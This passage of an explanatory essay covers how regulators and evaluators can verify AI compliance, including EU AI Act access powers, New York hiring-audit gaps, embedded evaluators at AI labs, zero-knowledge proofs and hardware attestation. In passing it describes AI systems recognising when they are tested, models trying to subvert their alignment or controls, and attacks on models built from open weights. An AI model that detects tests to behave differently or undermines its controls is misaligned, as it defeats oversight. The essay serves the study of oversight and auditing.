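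Online compliance checkers have the same weakness. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them and collected 48 reports from the eight that use questionnaires. They found that the checkers often failed to validate users' input, and they warned that relying on these tools may create a false sense of compliance. Birch could describe a risk process it never carried out and get a reassuring report.

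An inspector can make forgery harder by checking documents against evidence the provider did not write for the inspection. At Alder, the inspector could look up when staff first saved the two-point threshold and interview the manager who accepted the 1.4-point gap. Birch could still write a convincing risk assessment after release, but faking the earlier drafts, calendar entries and emails that real work leaves behind would be much harder.

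### Missing audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of their bias audit, which ought to be easy to check. Investigators for Wright, Muenster and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

They could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can override a human conclusion. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the definition covers their tools, and they do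 not have to publish that decision.

The compliance rate therefore depends almost entirely on what share of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody outside knows. If 5% did, about 20 of them owed an audit, and the 18 reports would mean roughly 92% complied. If half did, the rate would be about 9%. Querying the hiring tools wouldn't help, because the same tool can be covered at one employer and not at another, depending on how much weight recruiters give its score.

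Auditors also had difficulties when employers cooperated. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits and found that unclear definitions and poor access to data made the audits hard to carry out (*Auditing Work*, 2024).

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined the city's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 cases of potential non-compliance. The difference suggests that the department's review was not thorough, but to confirm these cases, the auditors too would have needed to know how each company used its tools.

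The city could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring every employer to state whether it uses a covered tool. A missing statement would then be a breach that anyone could see. Authorities could check a "no" against the employer's software contracts and its instructions to recruiters.

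## Legal powers and technical proofs that reach beyond the endpoint

Documents are easier to trust when an inspector can check them against the system, its data and the accounts of the people who built it. This requires either a legal right of access or the provider's cooperation. A few technical methods also let a provider prove specific facts about a system without revealing confidential details.

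### What national authorities can demand

The AI Act gives national authorities powers to supervise high-risk systems and gives the Commission separate powers to supervise general-purpose models. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 74*, *Article 92* and the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

| Who asks | What they can demand | When |
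|---|---|---|
| National authority | Documentation, and the training, validation and testing datasets | When relevant, and only as far as its tasks require |
| National authority | Source code | After a reasoned request, if the code is necessary to assess conformity and other checks are exhausted or insufficient |
| Commission | API access, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, and any access that employees have | When other information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risk |

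Neither article gives journalists or researchers a right of access.

The hiring tool's provider can give an authority remote access to its datasets. An official could then count how many of the old applications came from women without copying anyone's CV.

Source code takes longer to get. Suppose an authority finds only 57 of its 60 marked CVs in the tool's logs, and the provider says a harmless filter removed the other three. The authority would first read the documentation on the filter and check the stored data. If these don't settle the matter, it can argue that it needs the code, using the identical-outputs argument to explain why more queries would not help.

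The conditions for accessing source code refer only to the technical requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, so a dispute about quality management under Article 17 would not meet them. Article 74 does not mention weights, and it is unclear whether "source code" includes them.

The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019, which Article 74 applies to AI systems, also lets authorities inspect premises unannounced and acquire products under a cover identity. Article 74 lets them exercise both powers remotely. An official could plausibly open an account with the hiring tool in the name of an invented employer, which would make it much harder for the provider to give the authority better answers than it gives its customers.

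### What the Commission can demand

For general-purpose models, the AI Office normally starts by requesting documents and information. If these are not enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing access.

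The implementing regulation, adopted on 20 July 2026, makes this power much more concrete. The Commission can ask to inspect and modify a system's state during an interaction, and can set minimum speeds for its access. Speed matters because measuring rare failures takes many queries. A test of three million queries would take about 35 days at one query a second, but a little over eight hours at 100 a second.

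The Commission may also require a provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the provider from learning the test questions and preparing for them. It doesn't guarantee that the model the Commission tests is the one customers use, so the Commission would still need to compare the two.

Independent experts may carry out the evaluation. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the choice of experts, since many of the people with the most experience inside AI companies gained it under contract with those companies.

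The Commission can order interim measures without a full evaluation, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a breach (a *prima facie* finding). A reproducible dangerous output could contribute to such a finding. But before imposing a fine, the Commission must issue preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information.

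The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet.

### The dispute over how much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system will miss too much. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If the hiring tool refuses an improper request, for example, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it before it reached the model. That matters if the same model is also available without the filter.

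Access to the weights makes the search for failures much more efficient. Many attacks use the *gradient*, which measures how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. A tester who can only send queries could estimate it one part at a time:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

Here f is the score, x is the input, h is a small number and eᵢ changes only part i. Estimating the full gradient this way takes a million and one queries for a scanned CV with a million pixels. A tester with the weights can get the gradient from one backward pass through the network, which typically takes about twice as much computation as scoring the CV. Testers without the weights can use methods that need fewer queries, but the estimates are noisier. If the tool rounds its scores to whole numbers, most single-pixel changes would show no effect.

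The advantage is smaller for language models, because text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive. They also note that several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 used text first developed by attacking an open model, a method available to anyone with an API account.

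Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting to their politics. Queries can only turn up examples of flattery or fail to find any. With internal access, the auditor can train a classifier to detect from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't do better than guessing, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of balanced replies, though a better classifier might still find something. If the classifier succeeds, the model has the information but doesn't necessarily use it to flatter users.

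Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. In their classification, an auditor with unrestricted access to the weights but without these materials can't evaluate the developer's methods or data. An inspector could examine every weight in Alder's and Birch's identical models and still not know which company had looked for risks before release.

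Cen and Alur argue that every audit should at least include querying, mainly because it tests the finished model that people will use. Querying is also easy enough to repeat after every update and lets auditors test situations that have not yet occurred. They add that software is easier to test than a human hiring team, whose members could hide their real preferences during an audit.

That comparison is too favourable to software. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That guarantee does not hold if the provider switches models or the system recognises the test. They partly concede this later in the paper by listing protection against manipulation as a subject for further work.

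Their treatment of the burden of proof is more useful for legislators. A provider has little reason to give an auditor more evidence if the law presumes that its system complies, but it has to disclose evidence to pass the audit if the law presumes that the system doesn't. The choice of presumption matters most for duties that queries can't check. If Birch never assessed its risks, an authority might never be able to prove that from outside, but Birch would struggle to prove that it had assessed them. The AI Act already moves part of this burden to providers by requiring a technical file that demonstrates compliance.

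The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. Cen and Alur ask what access every auditor should have, and accept that some audits need more. Casper and colleagues ask what a rigorous audit requires, and include query-based tests among its methods. They still disagree, mostly about how much access should be the default. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary and hard to standardise, while Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes justify more scrutiny. For the AI Act, an auditor's access should depend on the duty being checked. An auditor checking whether a chatbot tells users it is an AI does not need its weights, but one checking whether anyone examined the training data needs documents and interviews.

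### Secrecy and security

Providers have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copied the hiring tool's weights could run it without paying or study it for weaknesses, and its training data contain real people's CVs. Companies also have an interest in avoiding scrutiny. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

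One compromise is to let auditors run their analyses through a special API while the weights stay on the provider's servers. In another, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Both need care, because an analysis can leak the weights indirectly. Suppose the API returns a layer's output Wx for any input x the auditor chooses, where W is the layer's weight matrix. If the auditor sends an input with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the output is one column of W. For a layer with 4,000 inputs, 4,000 such queries would recover all of W.

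Auditors can instead work on the provider's premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. Financial auditors also see confidential records, under contracts and professional rules that penalise leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors because competitors regularly try to hire them. The comparison is reasonable for trade secrets, but each additional person with access to the weights adds some risk.

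The Commission's rules also address concerns about secrecy. The Commission must assess experts' security protocols before appointing them, and the experts must maintain those protocols throughout their appointment. Secrecy therefore rarely justifies refusing an inspector access, though it does justify controlling how the inspector gets it.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Evaluations of Anthropic in 2026 show what closer access can change. They were voluntary and did not assess compliance with the AI Act, but they covered matters similar to those in Article 55, such as whether a developer can detect and reduce serious risks.

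METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report in May. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version of the report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would pursue unintended goals in high-stakes settings. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they had access to the company's internal report, but not to its staff or systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

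An endpoint test could not have produced this finding, because a company's monitoring of its own AI agents leaves no trace in the answers customers get. The published report did not include the examples either. But the reviewers depended on a document Anthropic had written, so they could not have noticed an incident that Anthropic had missed or omitted. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It required no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

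Two assessments in November used much more material. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and a lot of other data. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

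The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of this kind of access. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore learned more about METR's opinion than they could have from querying a model, but they can't check how METR reached it.

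Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this a serious problem. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. An evaluator's verdict therefore rests largely on judgment, and other researchers can't improve the methods if they never see the evidence. The objection applies less to duties with clear criteria. If an inspector reports that a hiring tool's provider kept logs for four months instead of six, readers don't need to see the logs to understand the finding.

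### Assessors inside AI companies

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to examine the material and share their conclusions. It was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under this arrangement, Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but can still require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether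 it thinks a redaction was justified.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The published terms of two of these pilots differ considerably from Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| Arrangement | Team and length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Models, safety practices and risk management |
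| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site staff for six weeks | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" covering training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.

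In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers employee-level access. According to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. Findings from a limited review can still be correct, but an assessor who reviews only alignment tests can't vouch for security or incident reporting.

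Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the strongest reason for placing evaluators inside AI companies. External testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behavior behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Some of the most serious risks may also arise while a company uses a model internally, when outsiders have no endpoint to query.

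In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Arrangements like METR's depend on agreements with the companies, whereas a provider that refuses the Commission's request for access risks a fine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden model

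Most high-risk systems will never be inspected on site by a team of six. Technical proofs could let a provider demonstrate some facts remotely, which Marino and Lane consider especially useful where models and data come from suppliers whose claims may not be reliable. They describe verification without direct access as an open problem, although researchers are exploring several methods.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For the hiring tool, it would work as follows:

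1. The provider computes a *commitment* to its weights, C = H(W, r), where H is a hash function, W is the weights and r is a random number that keeps C from giving anything away. It deposits C with the authority.
2. The authority sends a CV, x, and the tool returns a score, y.
3. The provider translates the calculation into a long list of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them.
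4. The authority checks the proof using only C, x and y.

The exact statement proved is:

There exist W and r such that C = H(W, r) and f(W, x) = y

Here f is the agreed program that turns weights and a CV into a score. If the tool returned 62, the proof shows that the committed weights give that CV a 62. If the underlying cryptography is secure, a provider that had used a cheaper model would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

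It may seem surprising that anyone could check a huge calculation without repeating it. A simple test for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, shows how random checks make this possible. Suppose someone claims that A × B = D, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The checker picks a random vector v and tests whether:

A(Bv) = Dv

Using a random vector to check whether a matrix D equals the product of two n × n matrices A and B takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing A × B the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 4,000, that is 48 million instead of 64 billion. If the calculation uses whole numbers modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, a wrong D passes with a probability below one in 10¹⁸. Zero-knowledge systems combine similar checks with commitments that hide the matrices.

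Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking it. A language model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹³ for a CV of 1,000 tokens, and the proof must cover all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool scores a CV in half a second and that a proof takes 10,000 times as long, or about 83 minutes. Proving all 48,200 scores from one month would then occupy a single machine for more than seven years.

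Random sampling makes this manageable, and Guo and colleagues' method for detecting model substitution relies on it. The provider first commits to every answer it gave, and the authority then chooses which ones the provider must prove. As with the marked queries, a random sample of 60 would probably expose a provider that used another model for 5% of its answers. At 83 minutes each, the 60 proofs would take three and a half days on one machine.

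The same technique can prove results over many inputs. For example, it can prove that the committed model passes men's and women's CVs at rates within two percentage points of each other on a given test set. An authority could then confirm a measured rate for a model it has never seen. Whether the result holds for real applicants still depends on how well the test set represents them.

The proof also covers only what f includes. If separate software extracts text from the CV or adds hidden instructions before the model runs, the proof does not cover that step. Proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so the proved model may be a rounded version of the one in use, and an applicant near the cut-off could get different results from the two versions. Because Alder and Birch have the same weights, both could prove the same scores, although only Alder's staff assessed the risks.

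### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware offers a cheaper route that depends on trusting a chip instead of a mathematical proof. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. They also contain a secret key that the manufacturer installed. *Attestation* uses this key to identify the software in the protected area:

1. The chip loads the hiring tool and computes a hash, m, of its code and weights.
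2. The authority sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old reply.
3. The chip signs m and the random number with its secret key.
4. The authority checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares m with the hash of a version that someone has inspected.

The chip's signed reply proves only that a chip with a valid key loaded software with hash m and replied to this request. To link individual scores to that software, the program can create a key pair inside the protected area, have the chip include the public key in its signed reply, and sign each score with the private key.

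The tool runs at close to its normal speed because nobody has to prove each multiplication. The main drawbacks are the need for suitable chips, a modest slowdown and the work of inspecting every new version, since any update to the code or weights changes m.

Attestation can help verify compliance with Article 12, about which queries alone establish almost nothing. An inspector could read the code once, confirm that it writes a log entry before returning a score, and use attestation to check that the same code is still running a year later. The provider might still delete entries after they leave the protected area, so the inspector would also need external timestamps or sequentially numbered entries.

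It can also let an authority test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the provider. The provider loads its weights into the protected area, and the authority loads its private test cases. An agreed program then runs the test and releases only the overall result.

The provider usually has physical control of the chip, so it could try to break the chip's protections. Researchers have broken such protections before, sometimes by tampering with the hardware, and anyone with a stolen key could sign false statements about any software. The manufacturer could also make a mistake or cooperate with the provider. Even if the chip is sound, the provider could keep one attested machine for the authority and serve customers from another. To rule this out, employers or their software would have to check the signature on every score.

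A matching hash also reveals nothing about quality. If the inspected version was biased, attestation proves that the biased version is running.

### Proofs of training data

A provider can also commit to its training data and then prove that these data produced the model. One method relies on rerunning parts of the training:

1. Before training, the provider commits to the dataset, the order in which the model will see it, the training code and the random seed.
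2. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to each saved version, called a checkpoint.
3. Afterwards, the verifier chooses some intervals at random and receives the checkpoints and data for them.
4. The verifier repeats the training for each chosen interval and compares the result with the provider's next checkpoint.

If Wₖ is checkpoint k and W′ₖ₊₁ is the verifier's result from retraining, the check is:

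distance(W′ₖ₊₁, Wₖ₊₁) ≤ τ

The tolerance τ is needed because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The check supports the claim that, in the chosen intervals, the committed data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next within the tolerance. For the other intervals, it provides statistical evidence but not proof. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle cover every step without revealing any data, but it would have to account for every operation in the training run.

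Suppose the provider saved 1,000 checkpoints and the verifier repeats 60 of the training intervals between them. This would take about 6% of the original training compute, or 18,000 chip-days for a 30-day run on 10,000 chips. It would probably expose a provider that used undeclared data in 5% of the intervals, but would have only a 6% chance of catching one that did so in a single interval. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, 1,000 copies of the weights fill 200 terabytes, and the extra information needed to resume training can multiply that several times. For a small hiring model, an inspector could repeat the whole training run.

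The commitment to the dataset is useful by itself. The provider can build a Merkle tree by hashing each application, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove that one application is among about a million, the provider need only reveal 20 other hashes. If it sorts the entries by hash, it can also prove that a file is absent by revealing the two adjacent hashes that the file's hash would fall between. A publisher could use this to check whether a provider's committed dataset contains a particular article, but only in exactly the same form, because changing even one comma changes the hash.

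Large gaps remain even if every check succeeds. If a provider starts from a model that another company trained, the proof doesn't cover the data behind the starting weights. The training data may also include synthetic text written by a model that was trained on pirated books. Someone has to set up the commitments before training begins, so the method can't recover the history of a model already on sale.

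The committed records can also be wrong. A false label still has a valid hash, and so does a CV that the provider had no right to use. An inspector with access to the dataset could check some of the labels, but would still not know whether anyone had examined the data for bias before release.
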